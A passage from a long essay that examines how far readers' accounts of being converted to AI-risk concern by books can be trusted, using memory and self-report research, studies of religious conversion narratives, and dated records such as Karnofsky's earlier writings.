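| Existential Risk Observatory | An article or video | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics | Eight weeks of debate | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, worried | Eight weeks of debate | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

The last two rows use medians and the others averages, so the factors are only a rough guide. Still, a reader who goes from 5% to 40% has multiplied their odds by nearly 13, far more than any factor in the table. If conversion accounts described what usually happens to readers, the factors ought to be much bigger.

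The accounts could still accurately describe what happens to a few people. Georgiadis's average rise of 6.8 points might mean that everyone went up by about 7, or that one person in eight went from 5% to 60% and the rest didn't change. Similarly, after the first meat class, one student in eight might have given up meat completely, as Goodall did, or most might have skipped an occasional burger. At Harvard, the 29 people who went up must have risen by more than 20 points on average, so large jumps can happen within an hour or so. If a book transformed the views of just 1% of its 100,000 readers, it would produce 1,000 converts, far more than have ever published an account, but a researcher who gave the book to 100 people would expect to find only one.

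The tests also differ from the experiences people write about. Tallinn spent most of a year on Yudkowsky's essays, and Guyer and cipher each read a whole book, while most participants in these studies spent minutes on a text they hadn't chosen. More time might have produced bigger effects, though 80 hours did little to change the sceptical forecasters' views.

A survey taken right after people read a text could overstate or understate its effect. The effect may fade, as it did at Occidental College, or it may arrive late. The danger in *Superintelligence* took several weeks to feel real to the London cyclist, so a survey at the end of the audiobook would have recorded no change. Results from a survey months later are also hard to interpret, because opinion about AI changes anyway. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory began asking Americans to name three events that might cause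 human extinction within a century, and the share who mentioned AI without prompting has since reached 24%. Only a comparison group could separate a book's lasting effect from this wider change in opinion.

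## How well people remember what changed their minds

Most readers who credit a book with changing their minds have no record of what they thought beforehand, so they rely on memory. They can be wrong about what they used to believe, how much their views changed, or what caused the change. Psychologists and political scientists have tested people's accuracy on all three, but with subjects such as school busing and nylon stockings rather than AI.

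### What people think they used to believe

Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked American high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, which meant taking children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. According to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), Goethals and Reckman brought students together a week or two later to discuss busing. Each group had three students who all supported it or all opposed it, and a fourth whom the researchers had secretly given persuasive arguments for the other side. The fourth student made the opponents of busing much more moderate and turned most of its supporters against it.

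Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, warning them that the researchers had the answers and would check. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. No student said the discussion had changed their position, and most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

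Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this. Jeremy Dean points out in *Our Secret Attitude Changes* that students in a comparison group, who had no discussion, remembered their answers correctly. The students who had the discussion probably weren't just pretending to agree with a forceful classmate either. If they had been, they would have known what they really thought, and the warning gave them a reason to say so.

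People can also fail to notice that they have changed their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and felt they had freely chosen to do so. Their opinions moved towards what they had written, but they reported having already held the new opinions a week earlier.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested something closer to reading a book than to arguing with a classmate. At the start of a semester, they asked psychology students how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, on a scale from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). They invited back students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students read about 1,900 words presenting one side of the research. Wolfe and Williams chose the side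 at random, so some students read a case for their own view and others a case against it. The students then answered the same question, handed in the sheet, and tried to circle the number they had chosen the first time. A second experiment, with 117 students, gave similar results.

In the table, 1 is the strongest form of a student's original view, whichever view that was, and 5 means unsure.

| Text the student read | First answer | Answer after reading | First answer as the student recalled it |
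|---|---|---|---|
| Against their view, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| For their view, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Against their view, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| For their view, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read the case against their view moved by nearly 1.8 points, but remembered moving by only about 0.4.

The opposing text didn't cause all of this, because students who read a case for their own view also drifted slightly towards the middle, and remembered having started nearer the middle than they had. Wolfe and Williams invited only people who had given strong answers, and some of them had probably answered more strongly than they usually would. If we subtract this drift, the opposing text moved students' beliefs by about 1.4 points and their memories of their old beliefs by about 0.9, nearly two-thirds as much.

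Wolfe and Williams found that students who showed a better understanding of the text, by recognising its sentences or listing its evidence, were no better at recalling their old beliefs. A reader who can explain Bostrom's argument in detail may therefore still misremember what they thought before reading it.

The experiments probably exaggerate the problem for people who had firm views. Wolfe and Williams chose a subject that most students would not have strong views on, because they had no children. A number that someone picked on an online form two months ago is also easy to forget. Dean thinks people would remember long-held, emotional attitudes more easily. A researcher who had argued publicly against AI risk would probably remember doing so. But many people who opened *Superintelligence* in 2014 had at most a vague opinion about extinction by AI, and had never put a number on it.

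Asking people to recall their past opinion before stating their present one did not make their recall more accurate in a student research project by Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014), *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*. The question was whether television violence causes real violence. People who recalled their old answer first were wrong by 2.0 points on average, and those who gave their current opinion first were wrong by 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

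An experimenter reminded a third group of their old answers before asking what they thought now. Their answers had changed by only 1.7 points, compared with about 2.6 in the other two groups. They may have wanted to look consistent, or the reminder may have made them think again. Either way, an interviewer who has found a reader's old blog post should ask for the reader's present view before mentioning the post.

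### How much people think they changed

A change question asks directly whether something changed the respondent's view. Pollsters used one in Alabama in 2017, after several women accused Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct against them when they were underage. They asked 575 voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely.

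It would be strange if the allegations had really won Moore so many supporters. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway. They call this response substitution, which here means that people who are asked how their view changed say what their view is instead.

The researchers tested this with Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator from Minnesota who was little known outside his district. Participants read a short description of him, including an accusation of sexual harassment that he denied. When asked in a change question whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat, 87% of Democrats said less likely, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference.

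Other participants first had a chance to say how likely they were to support Cornish. Fewer Democrats then said the accusation had put them off. Across nine such tests, giving people this chance cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. This is what response substitution predicts, because people who have already stated their opinion have less need to express it through the next question.

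Graham and Coppock's alternative is the counterfactual question, in which people say what they think now and what they would think without the information. In a survey about the impeachment of Donald Trump, they reminded people that he had withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. They asked how strongly people supported impeachment on a scale from 1 to 7, and then how they would have answered if they hadn't known about the aid. Of about 4,000 people, 72% gave the same answer both times, and support was on average only 0.16 points higher with the information than without it.

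To test how accurate such answers are, Graham and Coppock first measured the accusation's real effect. They randomly gave people the description of Cornish either with or without the accusation, and compared how much the two groups supported him. They then asked everyone to guess how they would have answered in the other group.

| Effect of the accusation on support for Cornish | Democrats | Republicans |
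|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to the change question | Less likely to support him (87%) | No change (57%) |
| Counterfactual question, on a 7-point scale | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomised comparison, on the same scale | +0.02 | −2.01 |

The accusation greatly reduced Republicans' support for Cornish but barely changed Democrats' support, which was already low. Someone relying on the change question would have concluded the opposite.

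Graham and Coppock made 20 such comparisons, using ten pieces of information and both parties. The change question gave the wrong direction in 12, and the counterfactual question in 3. They originally wrote that in all three of those cases both estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects this to two. The exception is the Democrats' answers about Cornish, where an estimate of −0.49 is clearly below zero. None of the corrections in the errata affects the conclusions.

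The change question did no better than a coin toss at identifying the direction of an effect. A coin toss would be wrong in about 10 cases out of 20. Some of the real effects were tiny, though, and even a good method will often get the direction of a tiny effect wrong.

The comparison also makes the counterfactual question look more accurate than it is, because each person's first answer went into both the counterfactual estimate and the randomised comparison. If the groups were the same size, the randomised result makes up half the weight of the counterfactual estimate. For Republicans, half of the randomised result of −2.01 is about −1.0, so their guesses contributed almost nothing to the counterfactual estimate of −1.07. Graham and Coppock acknowledge that people often guess wrong. In 12 of 40 checks, one group's guesses differed detectably from what the other group had said. They treat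 the answers as a measure of what people believe about an effect, which may differ from the actual effect.

The question "Did *Superintelligence* change your mind about AI?" asks readers to report a change in their own views. A reader who is very worried about AI may say yes to express that worry, even if the book didn't change their mind. Gates asked AI researchers the same kind of question months after interviewing them.

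People overstate how much their views changed when a question about the change gives them a chance to express an opinion. They understate it when they try to recall an old opinion, because they start from their present one. So evidence that people overstate change can be consistent with the busing experiment, in which people had changed their minds and denied it. The same reader might say that Bostrom's book had a huge effect and, a minute later, remember having been almost as worried before reading it.

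### Why people sometimes remember too much change

People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much they have changed. Conway and Ross (1984) studied people who took a course in study skills and later tried to recall how they had rated their skills beforehand. They remembered rating themselves lower than they had, which made the course look more effective. Graham and Coppock cite several studies in which people similarly exaggerated how much they had improved.

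In 1989 Michael Ross proposed an explanation for both mistakes, which Wolfe and Williams summarise. People who can't remember an old opinion work it out from what they think now and an assumption about whether such things usually change. Most people assume that their opinions on social questions are stable, so they conclude that they have always thought what they think now. People who take a course expect it to improve them, so they conclude that they were worse before it.

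Suppose a reader put the risk from AI at 20% before reading a book and puts it at 35% afterwards, but can't remember the first number. If they assume their views on such things are stable, they might recall 30% and think the book did little. If they have heard that the book changes people's minds, they might recall 5% and say it changed theirs a great deal. The book raised their estimate by 15 percentage points in both cases, but they would report a rise of 5 or 30.

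Ross's theory can explain almost any mistake afterward, because a researcher can always say the person must have assumed stability or change. It makes a prediction only when researchers find out in advance which assumption a person holds. For readers of books about AI, that would mean asking them before they start whether they expect the book to change their minds.

Wolfe and Williams also suggest a simpler explanation, that when people try to remember what they used to believe, their present beliefs and the text they have just read come to mind most easily. This explains well why people fail to notice that their beliefs have changed, but it doesn't explain the study-skills course, where people remembered their past selves as more different from their present selves than they had been.

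### What people think caused the change

Even a reader who remembers their old view correctly may be wrong about why they gave it up. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they look for a plausible cause, much as a stranger would.

"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

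Another study tested whether readers can tell which part of a text affected them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The extract affected students about equally with or without the passage, perhaps because the drowning was so upsetting that a messy crib couldn't add much. But 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the emotional impact. Similarly, a reader might credit Bostrom's paper-clip AI with convincing them because it is the most memorable thing in his book, even if they would have found the book just as convincing without it.

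When there are two possible causes, people can also credit the wrong one. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together, although nobody could reach one while holding the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had earlier shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and that the moving cord hadn't.

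Nisbett and Wilson suspect that people look for causes as large as the effects and overlook small ones. The insomniacs in one of their studies blamed stress or neurosis rather than an overheated room or smoking just before bed. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone who changed career over AI because of a friend's remark at dinner may credit a long and serious book instead.

Nisbett and Wilson don't think people are always wrong. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about someone applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Afterwards the women rated her and said how much each detail had influenced them.

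People who read a file about a woman and then rated her were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of her intelligence (the effects they reported had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones). They were much less accurate about their ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). Other people, who never saw the file and only estimated how such details would affect them, were about as accurate as the readers on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were relying on shared ideas about what matters. Most people know that good academic results are a sign of intelligence, so they can name the right cause without having observed their own thinking.

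Most educated people know that an argument is a respectable reason to change one's mind, so they might say Bostrom's argument convinced them even if it didn't.

### How far to trust people's explanations

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better. They also accept that some passers-by may have denied that position affected them to avoid looking foolish.

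Other psychologists were more critical. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that people in their studies may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to want. It also objects to their use of strangers' guesses. If a stranger and I both say that I am angry because someone hit me, our agreement doesn't show that I lack special knowledge of the reason. The correlations in the job experiment are also imprecise, because each was calculated from only five details. A later reanalysis found evidence that people did have some access to their own thinking.

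Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report thoughts they were paying attention to, especially while having them. When asked about something they never noticed, such as the effect of a stocking's position on their choice, they can only guess. Ericsson and Simon also warn that general questions about what someone was thinking over a long period encourage more guesswork than questions about a particular occasion.

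Someone who has solved a problem might say that they broke it into smaller goals. That alone is weak evidence that they remember doing so, because people can easily say it without remembering anything. If they immediately describe particular goals that fit the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it, they probably do remember.

There is some reason to trust certain conversion accounts, because following an argument takes attention and a reader may well notice when an objection fails. The Lossfunk founder's account, for example, names both the old belief about rational goals and the one that replaced it. Reading notes such as Hogarth's have the added advantage of relying less on memory, since he took them as he read.

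Most accounts meet few of Ericsson and Simon's conditions. Their writers are answering a general question about why they changed their minds, and they describe months or years of thinking long after it happened. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what happened and fill the gap with what usually happens. Later experiments on other tasks found that people who described their thinking afterwards forgot or invented a good deal of it.

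A reader who remembers exactly how it felt to give up an objection on page 115 of *Superintelligence* can still only guess what they would have come to believe without the book.

### Former sceptics and people who always thought so

Someone who writes as a former sceptic may exaggerate how sceptical they were. Mike remembers thinking that extinction by AI was science fiction until he read *AI 2027*. He may have thought so, or he may have found it unlikely but slightly interesting, and now remember only the dismissal because he knows how much he has learned since. The people on the study-skills course made this kind of mistake, and they had put effort into learning, as Mike did during his six months of reading.

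Someone who says that a book told them what they had always thought may be overlooking a real change in their views. The students who changed sides on busing said much the same about their discussion. Even if the Doof Media reviewer had believed in AI risk for years, *Superintelligence* might have made them more confident, and they might now remember having been that confident all along.

The same problem weakens what Hyvärinen's friends most often told her, that AI risk had seemed important to them from the start. People whom a text had persuaded might say this too, if they had forgotten their earlier view. Not everyone forgets, so the answer is probably some evidence that a person's view didn't change, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

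Specific memories deserve more trust. Nielsen remembers other teenage worries that fit the 1980s, so he probably did worry about AI then. Those memories are weaker evidence of how much he worried, and later beliefs can most easily distort that part of his account.

People tend to assume that their opinions on social and scientific questions are stable, so a claim to have changed one's mind about such a question is usually better evidence of some change than a claim to have changed in a way people expect. The claim is weaker evidence if the reader expected to be converted, for example because friends had promised that the book would convince them. Either way, the claim does not show how large the change was.

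### A better question for readers of Superintelligence

An interviewer can avoid some of these mistakes by replacing "Did *Superintelligence* change your mind?" with several questions:

1. What chance do you now give that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control this century?
2. Imagine that you had never read *Superintelligence*, but that your conversations about AI, your other reading and the AI systems that companies have released were all the same. What chance would you give today?
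3. What chance would you have given in the week before you opened the book? What do you remember saying or doing at the time that makes you think so?
4. Name a claim in the book that you didn't accept before you read it. What did you think instead, and what in the book changed that?

The first question lets people express their worry, so they have less reason to express it in their other answers. The first two questions together form a counterfactual, and the gap between their answers is the change the reader credits to the book. The gap between the first and third answers is the total change. Someone who calls the book life-changing but answers 40% and 38% to the first two questions may mean that they admire it, or that it changed what they do about a risk they would have believed in anyway.

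The third question asks for a particular memory as well as a number, because people asked only for a number are likely to give one too close to their present one. The fourth, following Ericsson and Simon, asks for the content of a thought. A reader who can't name a claim may still have changed their mind, but the interviewer has less reason to think the argument was responsible.

The second question is the hardest to answer. People can easily imagine forgetting one fact about a state legislator, but someone who read *Superintelligence* ten years ago may have chosen their job, their friends and most of their later reading partly because of it. The question requires them to keep all of that the same, so their answer leaves out any effect the book had through those choices. The interviewer can ask which of those choices they would have made anyway, but they will have to guess.

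## How audience and convention shape a conversion story

Even someone who remembers everything correctly has to choose what to put in a conversion account, and the choice depends partly on who will read it. Sociologists of religion ran into this problem decades ago when they studied why people join new religions, because most of their evidence was what converts told them.

### Comparing converts with everyone else

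In 1965 John Lofland and Rodney Stark published a theory of conversion, based on converts to the Unification Church, that is still the most influential in sociology. They thought a future convert is unusually troubled, tends to look for religious answers, and reaches a turning point when old plans have failed or run out. The convert then makes friends in the group, has weaker ties outside it, and spends so much time with members that the new belief lasts.

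McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, suspects that Lofland and Stark partly mistook the structure of a story for the stages of a conversion. A story needs a problem, a search and a moment when everything makes sense. Converts know how their own story ends, so they pick out the events that lead there. Nearly everyone has had some crisis that could serve as the beginning, and if a convert didn't mention one, an interviewer would probably ask. McKinnon accepts that the converts told Lofland and Stark about their troubles, but doubts that we can tell from their stories whether they had more troubles than other people.

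Max Heirich had tested this in 1977 by comparing Catholic Pentecostals with people who hadn't converted. He found the usual explanations, such as personal stress, in both groups. If, for example, 70% of converts describe a crisis in the two years before they converted, and 70% of similar non-converts also describe one when asked, there is no sign that crises make conversion more likely, however sincerely the converts believe that theirs did. According to McKinnon, later research largely confirms another part of Lofland and Stark's theory, that most converts know someone in the group before they convert, and hear its message with that person.

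Researchers could do the same for AI risk by asking programmers who aren't worried about it whether they have read *AI 2027*, felt uneasy about technology or had a friend who kept recommending *Superintelligence*. If they report these experiences as often as worried programmers do, none of the experiences explains much of the worry, even if the worried programmers give convincing accounts of them.

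Lofland and Skonovd (1981), in *Conversion motifs*, distinguish six types of religious conversion. Some converts have a mystical experience, some try out a group's practices, and some grow attached to its members. Others convert at a revival meeting or under coercion. In the sixth type, which they call intellectual, a person studies a set of ideas alone, largely by reading, and comes to believe them before taking part in the group.

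Jaan Tallinn fits the intellectual type well, since he spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky's essays and then emailed him. The London cyclist fits less well, because conversations mattered both before and after the audiobook. But these types describe conversions largely as the converts experienced them, so someone who leaves friends out of the story will seem to have had a more intellectual conversion than they did.

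### "Then I thought, now I know"

Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, studied how converts talk. Snow had spent a year and a half observing Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in America. Its converts looked back on their earlier views as mistakes, following the formula "then I thought ... now I know", which Snow and Machalek take from two other sociologists. One man said that a hippie philosophy had left him "totally blind" to how miserable he was. A couple who had thought they were happily married now saw that there had always been barriers between them.

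Snow found that the converts often exaggerated their pasts, and sometimes made parts of them up. He and Machalek think the converts were reinterpreting their old lives in light of what they now believed, not trying to deceive anyone. Heirich suggested that the people he studied exaggerated how sinful they had been because it made their conversion seem more powerful. In memory experiments, people usually remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were, but someone telling a conversion story has a reason to exaggerate the difference.

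Mike credits *AI 2027* with getting him interested in AI risk, and his title, *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, follows the formula closely. This doesn't show that he exaggerated, since anyone who really had changed their mind after reading the research might choose the same title.

### How a group teaches its members to tell the story

Converts learn from the people around them what a good conversion story sounds like. James Beckford studied this among Jehovah's Witnesses in 1978. According to McKinnon's summary, the Witnesses make the Watchtower Society, the organisation that directs their religion, the main character in their stories. They describe recognising the truth slowly and carefully, without a flash of inspiration. This fits their theology, and Witnesses show that they understand that theology by telling the story in the approved way.

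Other groups have other conventions. Evangelical Protestants in the English-speaking world have traditionally emphasised their new belief. Born-again Christians in Venezuela and Malawi, where most people are already Christian, say more about giving up bad behaviour. Neo-pagans tend to say "I was always this way", although most of those in one study had been active in other religions.

Some of these differences probably reflect what happened. A Malawian who has believed in God since childhood can't accurately describe coming to believe in God. McKinnon complains that researchers too often assume this explains all the differences. The neo-pagans illustrate his concern, because their past religious activity fits badly with the claim that they had always been pagans.

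Some people who worry about AI, like Mike, used to think the risk was science fiction, while others, like Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's friends, said it had seemed important to them from the start. The friends may have been right about themselves. But people will be more inclined to remember an early sign of concern if their group admires those who saw the danger early, and to look for an old opinion they have given up if it admires those who change their minds. LessWrong's members probably admire both kinds of people.

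On LessWrong, the Spanish reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* copied dvd's convention of describing the reviewer's earlier views. The convention is good because it gives readers information that most reviews leave out. But because one reviewer copied the other, they didn't independently decide that their earlier views were worth mentioning.

### What Mike's opening does for a general reader

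Mike wrote his piece for "smart, skeptical people who haven't thought seriously about AI safety". He begins by guessing that the reader isn't worried about AI wiping out humanity, and then says, "I used to feel that way, too." He thus presents the reader as holding the view he held six months earlier. McKinnon describes the same technique in religious stories told to outsiders. The teller describes a past self who resembles the listener, so that the listener can imagine making the same change.

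Mike's earlier disbelief also makes him more credible to sceptics, who will trust a former sceptic more than a lifelong believer in AI risk. So he had a motive to mention it, and perhaps to make it sound firmer than it was. His account is still some evidence of what he used to think, since an honest writer who had always worried about AI would have had to begin the story differently.

Next, Mike credits a text, the scenario *AI 2027*. It is free online, so a reader who likes his story can read it the same afternoon. Nobody can repeat someone else's chance conversation, and he doesn't mention one in his account of how he changed his mind. A friend appears later in the piece, asking whether you would let your loved ones board a plane with a 1% risk of blowing up. The friend may have had nothing to do with Mike's change of mind, but if a friend had mattered as much as the scenario, saying so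 would have made the story less useful to a stranger. Writers who want to persuade strangers therefore have a reason to credit texts over people, even when they are truthful about both.

By mentioning the books, the course and the research papers, he counters the obvious objection that one scary article carried him away. But we learn little about what persuaded him, because he doesn't name the books or say what he learned from them. A passage halfway through is more informative. He imagines a reader asking why developers can't program AI never to harm humans, and says, "This was my first thought, too." He then explains that companies grow these systems, so there is no one place to put such a rule. Here he describes a belief he had and what replaced it, and the change concerns the second step of the outline. It is also convenient for him to have believed this, since he expects the reader to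 be asking the same question.

His decision to change career shows that he is serious. He uses the same kind of evidence for the experts he quotes, pointing out that some gave up money and prestige to warn the public. His career change also prepares the reader for the end of the piece, where he suggests learning more, writing to politicians, donating and working on AI safety.

Near the end, Mike describes another turning point, saying he only realised what was at stake once he had "fully internalized" that humanity could come to an end. He doesn't say when this happened or connect it with *AI 2027*. Including it in the opening would make the opening harder to follow, but a researcher trying to learn what changed his mind should ask him about it.

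### Telling insiders and employers

When Mike posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, he added a short introduction for its members. He calls them "friends", uses their abbreviations and asks how he could explain the subject better, but doesn't say how he came to believe in AI risk. He says he has since learned more about whether language models alone could lead to human-level AI, and about how much the forecasts depend on continued investment in computing power. He is saving both subjects for later posts. A newcomer who read only the original piece wouldn't know about these complications.

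Insiders have expectations too. LessWrong's members like people to admit uncertainty and put numbers on their beliefs, so a writer there has some reason to include doubts that Mike had reason to leave out. The cyclist's essay on LessWrong mentions a poor memory, winter darkness and an estimate of "maybe like 20%", but these untidy details don't prove that the writer ignored the audience.

McKinnon points out that the same person would choose different events from their life for a religious testimony, a job application and a divorce petition. Someone who applies to an AI safety organisation wants to seem thoughtful and committed. *Superintelligence* is a safe book to name, because the people reading the application will know it and probably respect it. The applicant may also have prepared an answer in case an interviewer asks how they got interested.

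An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that *Superintelligence* persuaded 20 of 100 applicants. On the application form, 16 of those 20 name it, but so do 32 of the other 80, who have read it and know that naming it makes a good impression. The book persuaded only a third of the applicants who name it. In an anonymous survey of the same applicants, 12 of the 20 name it, and only 4 of the others do. Fewer people name the book in the survey, but it persuaded three-quarters of those who do.

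By the same reasoning, an applicant who credits *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is more believable, since few people would expect fan fiction to impress an employer. Scott Alexander's joke about MIT students who credit an adviser in public and the novel in private relies on the same expectation. Once enough employers remember the novel fondly, naming it will be safer and therefore weaker evidence that it persuaded the applicant.

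### Is it fair to compare AI worry with religion?

People who worry about AI may object to this comparison, because a critic can easily dismiss their belief by calling it a religion, without answering any of their arguments. The Spanish reviewer, who thought part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case sounded theological, at least gave a reason for doubting it.

Sociologists studied religious converts first because there were many of them and they were willing to talk. Their findings also apply outside religion. Snow and Machalek illustrate this with what the writers Arthur Koestler and Ignazio Silone said about becoming communists. After converting, Koestler felt there was "an answer to every question". McKinnon thinks everyone reinterprets their past to some extent throughout their life, and that conversion only makes this easier to see.

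Snow and Machalek also list features of converts' talk that don't fit most AI accounts well. For example, converts come to explain everything by a single cause. The AI accounts contain little of this, and some of the writers, such as cipher and the Lossfunk founder, reject parts of the book that moved them.

Snow and Machalek's converts also refuse to compare their beliefs with anyone else's. When a newcomer to Nichiren Shoshu said its recruiting was just like Christian witnessing, an established member insisted the two weren't the same. Mike comes closer to doing this. He admits that people in technology have hyped cryptocurrency and virtual reality, then says, "But this is different." His reason is that AI experts are giving up income and prestige to warn people. Outsiders can check whether that is true, and whether people have made similar sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false.

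The last feature is that converts act as representatives of their group in every part of life. Changing careers because of AI partly fits this description, but so does becoming a doctor after a relative's illness.

Even if all these features fitted perfectly, they wouldn't show that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. Someone might start worrying about AI because a friend did, or because they enjoyed a novel, and AI systems might still be about to escape human control. Whether they will depends on things like how well developers can control their systems' goals, which can't be determined from a conversion story. Likewise, if a sceptic dismisses AI risk because their colleagues laugh at it, that doesn't make the risk real.

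How much weight we should give to other people's belief depends partly on how they came to it. Suppose we learn that a thousand people believe in AI risk because their friends do, and would have believed in it however weak the arguments were. Their agreement then gives us no reason to believe in it too. But the arguments are as good as they were before, and we still have to judge them.

A shared form doesn't make the stories false either. People who have had appendicitis tell very similar stories, in which a stomach ache gets worse, someone insists on going to hospital and a surgeon operates. The stories are alike because the illness usually goes that way and listeners don't need to hear about the rest of the day. Readers who change their minds about AI will likewise tend to describe an old opinion, something they read and a new opinion. The similarity should make us suspicious only if people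 tell the story in the same way when different things happened to them, as some of the neo-pagans seem to have done.

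## Accounts checked against what the person wrote earlier

A few of the people who say a text changed their mind about AI had written or spoken about the subject before they read it. Comparing their accounts with what they said at the time is a better test than checking whether the accounts resemble other people's. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio, said enough in public over the years to show roughly when their views changed.

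### How to check an account

The check takes five steps:

1. Find the earliest dated statement of the person's view. An interview, a blog comment or an old email will do.
2. Date the reading. Most people can't have read a book before it came out, but reviewers and the author's acquaintances may have.
3. Find the next dated statement after the reading.
4. List what else happened between the two statements, such as new AI systems, other books, new friends or a new job.
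5. Compare all this with the later account. See whether the person remembers the old view correctly, whether the change came when they say it did, and whether they have left anything out.

Suppose someone says that a book published in 2014 introduced them to the danger from AI, but they wrote a blog post worrying about that danger in 2010. Their account is wrong, even if they sincerely believe it. Dated records can rule out such an account, but they can't show what the person would have believed without the book. That is easier to guess when their earlier and later statements are close together in time, because fewer other things could have changed their mind in between.

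### Two reviews of one book

The blogger cipher had the shortest gap between earlier writing and later account. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in mid-September 2025. Cipher published a first review at page 49, calling the arguments simplistic, and a second after finishing the book, accepting its central thesis. In the second review, cipher mentions a California AI law as that week's news. Newspapers reported the law on 29 September, so cipher's view changed in about two weeks.

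Cipher did read other things in that time. On page 198, Yudkowsky and Soares mention Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10%, and cipher looked up his essays. Ord argued that language models are not inherently agents, so the classic story of an AI pursuing its own goals doesn't directly apply to them. Cipher noticed that this resembled the arguments in the first review. It was a respectable reason to return to the old view, but cipher kept the new one and decided that Ord was too optimistic about regulation. This makes it more likely that the book caused the change.

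In the second review, cipher also explained what had changed. Cipher had thought Yudkowsky and Soares were too alarmed about current AI projects, because such systems couldn't become a threat so quickly. After finishing the book, cipher thought that even a threat that took decades to develop would justify sounding the alarm now, a view compatible with the earlier belief about speed. A chapter on past complacency about the uncertain dangers of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants led cipher to admit that the first review had been complacent in the same way. But cipher still called it a major flaw that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI will want to stay switched on.

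The first review doesn't record what cipher thought before opening the book. The book had annoyed cipher by page 49 and may have made cipher more sceptical. If so, part of the later change was only a return to cipher's original view.

### Karnofsky's views before Superintelligence

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalls first hearing about Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007. He found the subject fascinating, accepted that a powerful AI might not share human values, and thought the problem deserved more attention than it was getting. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and he took this as a sign that experts had good arguments against it.

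His posts from the time agree with this. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), he wrote that there were "enormous risks and upsides associated with artificial intelligence" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He did not think the Institute was a good place to give money. In the comments that August, he said he had heard many ideas for reducing the risk of extinction and wasn't convinced that any of them would help noticeably. He also thought most people who dismissed the subject did so too quickly. In January 2012, he told a reader that he still held the views in the post.

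In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, one of its donors. In the transcript, he compared its work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He also proposed that advanced AI might work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but doesn't drive the car.

A year later this became the best-known part of a long critique. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections:

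- Even if the Institute built an AI with goals that a hundred brilliant people had checked, he thought the chance of disaster if anyone switched it on was over 90%. Complex plans usually fail when people can't test them first.
- The Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool shows the result to a person who decides what to do. He thought most software was of the second kind and that advanced AI could be too.
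- The Institute's scenario required several specific things to happen, including a sudden jump to an AI far beyond human ability. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky accepted in 2012 that a superintelligent agent would probably be a catastrophe, and his first objection makes AI sound more dangerous than even the Institute thought. He doubted that anyone needed to build such an agent and that the Institute could help. Anyone who describes him as a sceptic whom Bostrom frightened is wrong about what he believed at the start.

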